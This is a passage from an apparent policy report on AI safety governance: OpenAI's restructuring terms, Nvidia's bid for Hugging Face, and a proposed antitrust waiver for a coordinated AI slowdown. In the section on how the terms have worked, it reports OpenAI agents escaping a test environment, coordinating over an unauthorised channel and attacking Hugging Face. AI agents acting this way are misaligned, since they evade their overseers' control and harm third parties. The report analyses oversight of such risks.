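### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI's restructuring gave two state officials a chance to negotiate over safety. In 2024 the company planned to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which could raise money on more conventional terms. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI changed its plan to keep the nonprofit in control.

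Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta both relied on charity law when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Jennings and Bonta could therefore consider whether the restructuring protected the nonprofit's mission, which includes developing AI safely, without first finding harm to competition, as a merger authority would have to.

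In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for a series of commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) published the signed agreement. Its main terms on safety are:

- **Control.** The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them for as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- **Safety before profit.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
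- **The safety committee's approval.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- **Power over releases.** The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- **An independent chair.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
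- **A second separate director.** Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- **Resources.** The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- **Young people.** OpenAI must continue to reduce the risks that AI poses to teenagers and others.
- **Reporting.** The company must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

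*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) says these concessions ensure that "safety will be prioritized". An expert quoted in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025) thought they gave the safety committee a "pretty active role".

The terms go well beyond anything a competition authority has obtained from an AI lab. Kolter's right to attend meetings resembles the observer seat that Microsoft gave up, except that his committee can also stop a release. But the agreement does not define "safety and security", and the nonprofit could choose to give up the shares that secure its control. The method is also hard to repeat, because the attorneys general had this leverage only through OpenAI's status as a charity that wanted to restructure. Inflection was an ordinary company, so neither official could have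 reviewed its deal with Microsoft in this way.

### How the terms have worked

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. The testimony appears in a progress report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, which notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee predates the 2025 agreement, so some of the delays may too.

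A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and some 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

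The committee can halt releases and also oversees how OpenAI develops models. This second power matters because halting releases does little when the danger comes from a model still being tested. But the committee can act only on what it knows, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

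The group also doubts that the committee has the resources to do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. That description does not fit well with the agreement, which makes a committee of the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety.

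Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to provide resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. For the remaining four, OpenAI had complied only in part, the deadline had not passed, or the group could not tell whether OpenAI had complied. The group is a critic of OpenAI and relied on public information, but it did not call any commitment clearly broken.

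OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding deadlines, about six weeks early. On 9 September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, points out that nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. Those nine have to approve the company's plans as its directors and also supervise those plans on behalf of the nonprofit.

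OpenAI's written safety rules have also lagged behind its models. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and was supposed to specify safeguards for the most dangerous category of model before OpenAI built one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached that category for cybersecurity. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should already have put in writing, but credited it with slowing training and promising an update.

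Later that month, OpenAI scrapped a planned release, according to *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). A company can cancel a release for many reasons, so the cancellation alone is not evidence that the committee works.

The attorneys general have turned from negotiation to enforcement. California opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware also subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, California sued both the company and the nonprofit, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

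The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper supervision, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta sued under California's public-nuisance law and its unfair-competition law, which covers deceptive business practices as well as harm to rivals. The title page does not cite the state's charity law. The complaint also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents, though the 2025 agreement entitled Bonta's office to timely information about the company's operations. No court has ruled on these allegations.

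### The revised contract

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their partnership twice more after the CMA's decision, in October 2025 and April 2026. The table combines the CMA's description of the earlier contract with the terms OpenAI announced each time.

| | Before 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Microsoft only | Other clouds allowed, but the API stays with Microsoft | All products on any cloud |
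| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Models and products until 2032; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Models and products until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Yes | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap |

Between the two revisions, OpenAI agreed to a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The CMA had worried that Microsoft would deny rival cloud providers access to OpenAI's models, and the April terms remove much of the contractual basis for doing so.

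The AGI terms matter more for safety. Under the older contract, Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle keep the most powerful systems away from its commercial partner. Willison (2026) traces how the wording changed. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. In April 2026 they agreed that payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of what OpenAI's technology could do.

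The old clause gave both companies a financial stake in what should have been a technical judgment, because OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying that it had arrived. Ending the link between AGI and the payments removes that problem. But Microsoft now keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, and since October 2025 it has also been free to pursue AGI alone or with others. The nonprofit has lost a contractual way to limit Microsoft's access to those models, and Microsoft may have become another well-funded competitor in the race to build AGI.

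The licence could also limit what the safety committee can achieve. The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies it controls, which do not include Microsoft, and Microsoft did not sign the agreement with California. If the committee halts a release, OpenAI has to comply, but whether Microsoft could still use the model depends on the licence's terms for unreleased models. The CMA's decision mentions several restrictions on how each company may use OpenAI's technology, but most of the details are redacted.

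## Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The deal is an outright purchase, so it clearly counts as a merger, which was disputed for the Inflection and OpenAI deals. In Europe, however, Hugging Face earns too little to meet the usual thresholds for merger review. The deal also raises a new safety issue, because Nvidia would own the company that decides which models to remove from the site.

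### The platform and Nvidia's pledge

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chat app for teenagers. Its founders are French, and half of its employees work in Paris, according to Euronews (2026). It has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia's announcement of the deal. Hugging Face also writes free software for loading and running models, most notably a library called Transformers. Most users pay nothing, and Fortune (2026) puts the company's revenue at roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that, which Fortune takes as evidence that Nvidia mainly values Hugging Face's central position in open-source AI.

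Nvidia is the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. It is also in talks to buy, or invest more in, Reflection AI, which also makes open models, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia could therefore sell the chips, make some of the models and run the site where developers choose among them.

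Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. Developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. The pledge has no end date, and Nvidia named nobody to monitor compliance. Huang has since resigned, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*, so someone else will have to carry it out. An antitrust authority could make the pledge binding, but only if it first found a competition concern.

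### How Nvidia could steer developers

Nvidia could keep its promise to the letter and still favour its own chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) names this as the thing to watch. Imagine a small firm that wants to run a translation model on chips from AMD, one of Nvidia's competitors:

1. **Ranking.** The firm searches Hugging Face, and the top results are versions of models that someone has prepared for Nvidia chips.
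2. **Default software.** It loads one of them with Hugging Face's library, whose standard settings suit Nvidia chips. The model runs slowly on AMD's.
3. **Technical support.** It reports the problem. Hugging Face's engineers are busy with Nvidia's newest chip and take two months to fix it.
4. **Licence terms.** A new tool would solve the problem sooner, but its licence makes it free only for people who use Nvidia chips.

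Hugging Face never forces the firm to use Nvidia, but the firm may well buy Nvidia chips next time. Slow technical support would be the hardest of these tactics to prove, since engineers always have to put some problems first. Licence terms look like the weakest tactic because Hugging Face has released its main libraries under a licence that lets anyone copy and develop them. If Nvidia restricted later versions, competitors could keep developing the existing one.

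Nvidia would have a strong financial motive because it would own all of Hugging Face and so keep all the extra chip profit. If it made a profit of $20,000 on each chip (an invented figure), selling 7,500 more chips a year would make up for losing all of Hugging Face's revenue (7,500 × $20,000 = $150 million).

On the other hand, the site is valuable to Nvidia because nearly everyone uses it, and obvious favouritism could drive people away. Models are just files that developers can upload to other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. But a developer who leaves loses access to 18 million potential users, so most would probably tolerate a good deal of mild favouritism first.

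Nvidia might also learn about its competitors' unreleased products. A chip maker that wants popular models to work on its next product at launch has to tell Hugging Face's engineers about it in advance. It would hesitate to do so if those engineers worked for Nvidia, much as Google hesitated to show Scale AI its plans once Meta owned half of Scale.

The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai partly because customers had good alternatives. Anyone who wants to apply that reasoning to Hugging Face would have to show that other model-sharing sites are good alternatives too.

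### The DOJ inquiry and the letter to European authorities

The price is about 24 times the threshold above which US law requires companies of any size to report a deal, so the American authorities can easily review it. On 28 October 2026 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the DOJ was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

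The DOJ already had an inquiry, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it put pressure on chip buyers. France's competition authority said in July that its long-running antitrust case against Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Both inquiries concern Nvidia's broader conduct, so either could continue whatever happens to the Hugging Face deal.

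Ten civil society organisations have urged European competition authorities to investigate the purchase. They argue that open models could free Europe from depending on a few AI labs, but that Nvidia could then make it depend on one company's chips. *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a submission to the Commission by a coalition of civil society organisations, raised a similar concern two years earlier. It warned that Nvidia would use Run:ai's software to build "an additional barrier around its chip empire". The Commission cleared that deal without conditions later the same month.

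Bologa reports that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's pledge of neutrality. MLex expects, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, that the pledge will become the central issue in both the US and the EU. Bologa also says Nvidia is seeking exclusive arrangements that would tie Hugging Face to Nvidia's products, but does not describe them. If such arrangements exist, they would be hard to reconcile with the pledge.

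As of early December 2026, Nvidia has signed the deal and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. No authority appears to have approved the purchase or gone to court to stop it, and the European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal review.

### Whether the EU can review the deal

At the exchange rate in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026), Hugging Face's revenue of $150 million is about €129 million. Even if all of it came from the EU, it would fall short of the €250 million in EU turnover that the main EU test requires of each company. Hugging Face could reach the alternative test's €100 million only if it earned more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU (100 ÷ 129 ≈ 78%). The relevant turnover is probably even lower, making Commission jurisdiction less likely, because the $150 million is recent revenue scaled up to a year, while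 the legal tests use turnover from the last financial year.

The Commission could still review the deal if a member state referred it, as Italy did with Run:ai. After that review, according to Weil, EU competition commissioner Teresa Ribera stressed the importance of such referrals for checking deals that may cause problems. France has a particular interest in Hugging Face but no call-in power yet, so another country would have to act first unless the deal meets France's ordinary thresholds.

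Nvidia's court challenge to the Run:ai referral, brought on 10 January 2025, could close this route. Run:ai cost only $700 million, and Verdict notes that the case does not affect that purchase, so Nvidia was presumably thinking of later deals. Hugging Face is now one of them. The General Court is due to give judgment on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

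Geoffrey Gray, an Irish official, said a win for Nvidia would cause a "huge headache", because several national authorities could end up reviewing the same deal at different times (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). In the Hugging Face deal, Italy might accept Nvidia's pledge while Sweden asked for a stricter one covering the same website. Separate reviews might therefore be worse for Nvidia than the single review it is fighting in court.

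Germany may offer another route to reviewing the deal. At about €11.1 billion, the deal is far above the €400 million value threshold in German law. Hugging Face would also need substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection lacked, but with 18 million users worldwide it is much more likely to meet that condition. If it does, Germany could review the purchase itself or ask the Commission to do so, and neither step would depend on the call-in powers that Nvidia is challenging. The UK should find it even easier to establish jurisdiction because of its hybrid test.

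### How Hugging Face polices its platform

Hugging Face has to deal with files that attack the computers of people who download them, and with models that work as intended but help people do harm.

Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands as well as numbers. The computer runs those commands when it opens the file, so a file that looks like a language model can install malware. Hugging Face scans uploads with antivirus software, checks pickle files for suspicious commands and uses scanners from outside security firms. It shows the results next to each file, but has generally warned users about suspicious files rather than blocking downloads.

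The scanners miss some malicious models. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on the site that contained malicious code. A year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had broken the files so that the harmful commands ran before the loading failed. Hugging Face removed both within a day of hearing about them. It has also developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without commands.

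A file in the safer format can still contain a dangerous model. Virus scanners can't detect whether a model will help someone write malware or make sexual images of a classmate. To deal with such models, Hugging Face relies mainly on its content rules and on users who report violations. The rules forbid malware, sexual material involving children and nonconsensual sexual content, among other things. Staff can restrict access to a model, take it down or ask the uploader to make changes.

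In 2022, for instance, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an extremist message board. By then, the model was public and people had copied it. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that after another site, Civitai, banned models made to imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face also openly hosts many versions of well-known models that people have altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

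Uploaders can restrict access to their models by "gating" them, which requires people to give their contact details and sometimes wait for the uploader's approval. Meta gated its Llama models, but other users soon posted ungated copies. Hugging Face's staff decide what stays on the site, but nobody controls the copies that people have already downloaded.

Taking a model down still does some good, because most people look for models on Hugging Face and many won't search further. The site's dominance gives whoever enforces the rules some influence over what spreads, but it also gives the owner power over competitors, which concerns the DOJ. If developers came to distrust Nvidia and moved to ten smaller sites, competition might improve, but a model that one site removed would be easier to find on another.

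### What Nvidia's ownership could change

Nvidia says its engineering and infrastructure can improve the site's "safety, model evaluation" and reliability, but gives no details. Nvidia could pay for better policing. If a basic test for dangerous abilities cost $50 per model (an invented figure), testing all 3 million would cost $150 million. That is a year's revenue for Hugging Face and about 1% of what Nvidia is paying for it. The site may also need stronger defences, since OpenAI's escaped agents attacked it this year.

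The court in the St. Luke's case would have asked why this requires a merger. Nvidia could give Hugging Face money or lend it engineers without buying it. Hugging Face could also test only the few thousand most popular models, which would cost a small fraction of $150 million and catch much of the risk. However, Huang wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had approached him while considering the company's future, so a different owner may be a more realistic alternative than full independence.

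Nvidia also has a reason to want models to spread, because it profits when people buy its chips to run them, whoever made the model and whether or not it is safe. In July 2026 Huang published a letter, which about two dozen companies and groups also signed, urging US lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models (Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026)). Fortune (2026) quotes this line from the letter: "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity."

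That claim has some merit. Outside researchers can examine an open model closely, and a hospital can use one to find security flaws in its own network without asking a lab's permission. But a developer can't withdraw an open model after discovering it is dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do, and a company that sells chips is not well placed to judge that impartially.

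Hugging Face isn't neutral on this question either. Delangue signed the same letter, according to Fortune (2026), and the company benefits when people share models on its site. The purchase would strengthen that interest, but it may have a larger effect on decisions about individual models. Hugging Face's staff would have to judge complaints about Nvidia's own models, and Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether they could overrule their parent company. Nvidia also needs US export licences for its most advanced chips, which could make it quicker to remove a model that officials dislike, such as one from a Chinese lab, whether or not the model is dangerous.

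A competition remedy could interfere with safety measures. Suppose an authority made Nvidia promise to treat all model builders equally, and Hugging Face then removed a model that gave detailed help with cyberattacks. If the lab that built the model used AMD chips, it could complain that Nvidia was punishing a rival's customer. The promise would need a safety exception, and someone independent would have to check that Nvidia did not abuse it.

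Hardly anyone seems to have raised such points with the authorities. The DOJ's reported questions are about competition, and the passages that Bologa quotes from the civil society letter are about competition and Europe's "strategic autonomy". *Case T-15/25* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, summarises Nvidia's two arguments in the Run:ai case, and neither concerns safety. The DOJ declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. Nvidia has made the most explicit claim about safety of any party to this debate, and did so in favour of the deal.

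## The request for an antitrust waiver to slow AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and asked the US government to let competitors discuss how to do so. The request concerned agreements among competitors, not a merger, but it led officials to say publicly what they thought of safety as a reason for less competition.

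### What the labs asked for

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other leading labs verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought a lab pausing alone would mostly change which lab was ahead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

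Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He did not propose to halt training, but he thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

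Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the second step clearly raises an antitrust problem, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes the request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety without the talks themselves putting them in legal trouble. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not have to take part.

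OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted that "Dario is right".

By October the request looked broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Antitrust law treats permission to talk about safety very differently from immunity for an agreement to slow down.

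### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts don't read this literally, because almost every contract restrains somebody. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing, the best-known kind, and agreements among competitors to limit output (how much they make or sell).

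A rule-of-reason case usually has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, such as by leading to a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Companies care a great deal about which rule applies. The DOJ can prosecute per se offences as crimes, and executives can go to prison. Under either rule, customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss, but under the per se rule they don't have to prove that the agreement harmed the market as a whole.

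Courts make some exceptions for limits on output. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games, because sports teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist. It still struck down the cap. AI labs would find this exception hard to use, since each can build and sell a model without help from its competitors.

### A shared test result and an agreed release date

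Suppose three labs, A, B and C, sell most of the world's advanced models and have arranged to warn one another about dangers. A's testers discover that its unreleased model can break into a water company's control systems. A sends B and C the test, the result and a safeguard that seems to work.

A court would almost certainly judge this exchange under the rule of reason, because nobody has promised to make or sell less. A plaintiff would look for harm to competition and might find some if A's message also revealed that it planned to launch on 1 March. B might have been rushing to launch in February and could now slow down. The labs would answer that the exchange lets all three sell safer models. The plaintiff might reply that B didn't need A's launch date to run the test. If the labs leave out dates, prices and product plans, or send the results through an independent evaluator, they should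 usually win.

If the three labs also agree that none will release a model with this ability before 1 June, they are limiting output, and a court could well condemn the agreement per se, without considering the water company.

The labs might persuade the court to apply the rule of reason instead, but they would still have trouble defending the delay. Customers would be waiting months for better models, so the plaintiff could easily show harm. The labs would say they needed the time to build safeguards. The plaintiff would reply that each lab could build its own safeguards before launching, without agreeing on a common date. The true reason for the agreement is that none of the labs would wait while the others went ahead. But that amounts to arguing that competition is dangerous, a defence the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*.

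A third possibility is that B and C read A's results and each decides independently to wait. This is lawful, because Section 1 requires an agreement. But to an outsider, it looks like three competitors exchanged information and then all delayed their products. A plaintiff would ask the jury to infer a secret deal, so each lab would want a written record of its own reasons for waiting. A cautious lawyer might advise against sharing the results at all, so a rule aimed at coordinated slowdowns can also discourage labs from warning each other about risks.

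Some labs may already be holding back for this reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention, but it cites no evidence from either company. Labs also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

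### Pauses triggered by a test

Labs could also tie a pause to a test result instead of a date. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a lab stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notify the other labs, which would then stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the labs had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Under an intermediate option, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product.

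The same features that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The labs would need to notify one another, check that everyone had stopped, and penalise any lab that hadn't. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but labs could also ignore it much more easily.

A court might be more lenient with a pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. Felstead thinks this argument may have merit. But a lab's chief lawyer has to consider that finding out would take years of litigation, that losing could mean triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

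### How the enforcers answered

The Trump administration had shown little sympathy for AI regulation before Amodei's essay. In August David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without such limits, according to Fortune (2026).

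Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, gave the first public sign of how the administration saw the waiver. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and asking for the exemption made him more suspicious. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson did not name Anthropic, said he was giving his personal opinion, and noted that the president would set federal AI policy.

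Ferguson worries about combining a costly testing rule with an antitrust exemption. The rule alone might keep start-ups out of the market, but the established labs would still have to compete with one another. The exemption alone might let those labs stop competing, but their profits would attract new firms. With both, the labs could relax without fear of new competitors. In the remarks Godoy quotes, Ferguson did not discuss whether a slower pace would make AI safer.

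Amodei had already answered part of this in an August post archived by The Code. He said that Anthropic tries to support proposals that slow the leading labs and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic backed, exempts companies below a $500 million size threshold. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the best models but not those catching up. If a slowdown really worked that way, it would help the companies that a cartel normally tries to keep out. But the effect would depend largely on who set the limit. If the three leading labs set it just above their own current models, a challenger could catch up with them but never overtake them.

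A different US official was less dismissive. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that on 17 September a "top U.S. official" said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether these were a problem. This position fits the law better than a general refusal, because whether a collaboration is a problem depends on what the labs agree to do. In October, however, the administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building defences against competitors.

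Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, took almost the opposite view to Amodei. At Fordham University's annual competition conference in New York, she said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's headline. According to an extract published by the European Commission, one of her priorities is to stop big technology companies from extending their dominance into AI. In June she had warned that economic, technological and informational power was "increasingly concentrated in the very same few hands", and that AI was speeding this up, according to MLex (2026).

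Ribera and Amodei may partly have had different dangers in mind. More competition is an obvious protection against a few companies gaining too much power over society, but much less obviously one against labs skipping tests because they are afraid of falling behind.

Constantin points out that Europe has no comparable waiver to grant. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. The Commission has written a soft safe harbour for competitors who set sustainability standards, but not for AI safety. It can still reassure companies informally, as it did in April 2020 when it sent a "comfort letter" to makers of generic medicines who wanted to cooperate to prevent hospital shortages. Nobody had asked it for anything similar on AI when Constantin wrote, so an American waiver could have left the same labs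 exposed in Europe.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Nine days after Constantin's article, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four had illegally agreed to slow AI development, as reported in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

The subscribers will have to show an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors agreed to behave alike, not just that they did. Altman's and Musk's public replies to Amodei show that they shared an opinion, not that they promised to delay a product. OpenAI's promise on evaluators came closer to a joint commitment, but a lab can admit evaluators without releasing fewer models.

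The companies also have some protection when they lobby. Since a 1961 case about railway companies, the Supreme Court has generally held that asking the government for a law does not violate antitrust law, even if the requested law would reduce competition. This should cover a request for a waiver, but it wouldn't cover a private deal to slow down before the waiver was granted.

Speaking to competitors in public carries some legal risk. The FTC can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival does not accept. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers and had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war with its only competitor. Amodei's essay differs because it openly asks for government support for the coordination that would need it. A chief executive who named a release date and waited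 for others to match it would face much more legal risk.

Even if the subscribers prove there was an agreement, they will have to show how much it cost them. Someone who pays $20 a month would have to show that, without the agreement, a better model would have arrived sooner or the price would have been lower. The loss is hard to estimate for a product that did not exist.

### The FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

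On 30 September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI labs and METR, which evaluates their models, over AI's potential dangers. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If that was the model behind the Hugging Face attack, the inquiry predates the waiver request by at least two months, so it cannot be a response to it. The FTC was expected to demand information from the companies within weeks.

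This inquiry is separate from the argument over a slowdown, though the timing makes the two easy to confuse. Press reports describe it as concerning risks to consumers, not an agreement between competitors. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices without finding harm to competition. This gives it a more direct way to examine a lab's safety than merger review or Section 1 offers.

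METR's inclusion is more surprising, because it sells no frontier models. Amodei had named it as an example of an evaluator that labs should let in, and a coordinated pause would need an organization like it to confirm that every lab had stopped. An investigation could reveal whether METR is independent enough for that job. It could also make small evaluators reluctant to do such work, since they have far less money for lawyers than the labs do.

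### Leaving the law as it is

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection, and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several thought existing law was enough. One recommended working through a standard-setting organisation, which could write common safety tests within the current rules. Another thought the big developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public, so the government should regulate them directly instead of letting them regulate one another.

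This position is convincing for most cooperation on safety. Labs can share test methods, report accidents and write standards under the rule of reason, and they would probably win if someone sued. It is less helpful to a lab that fears being sued at all, and one of the experts accepted that this fear might prevent some useful cooperation. An agreement between labs on a release date would also probably still be illegal. People who hold this view may accept that, but they then need another way to slow the labs if a slowdown becomes necessary.

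### Guidance and review letters

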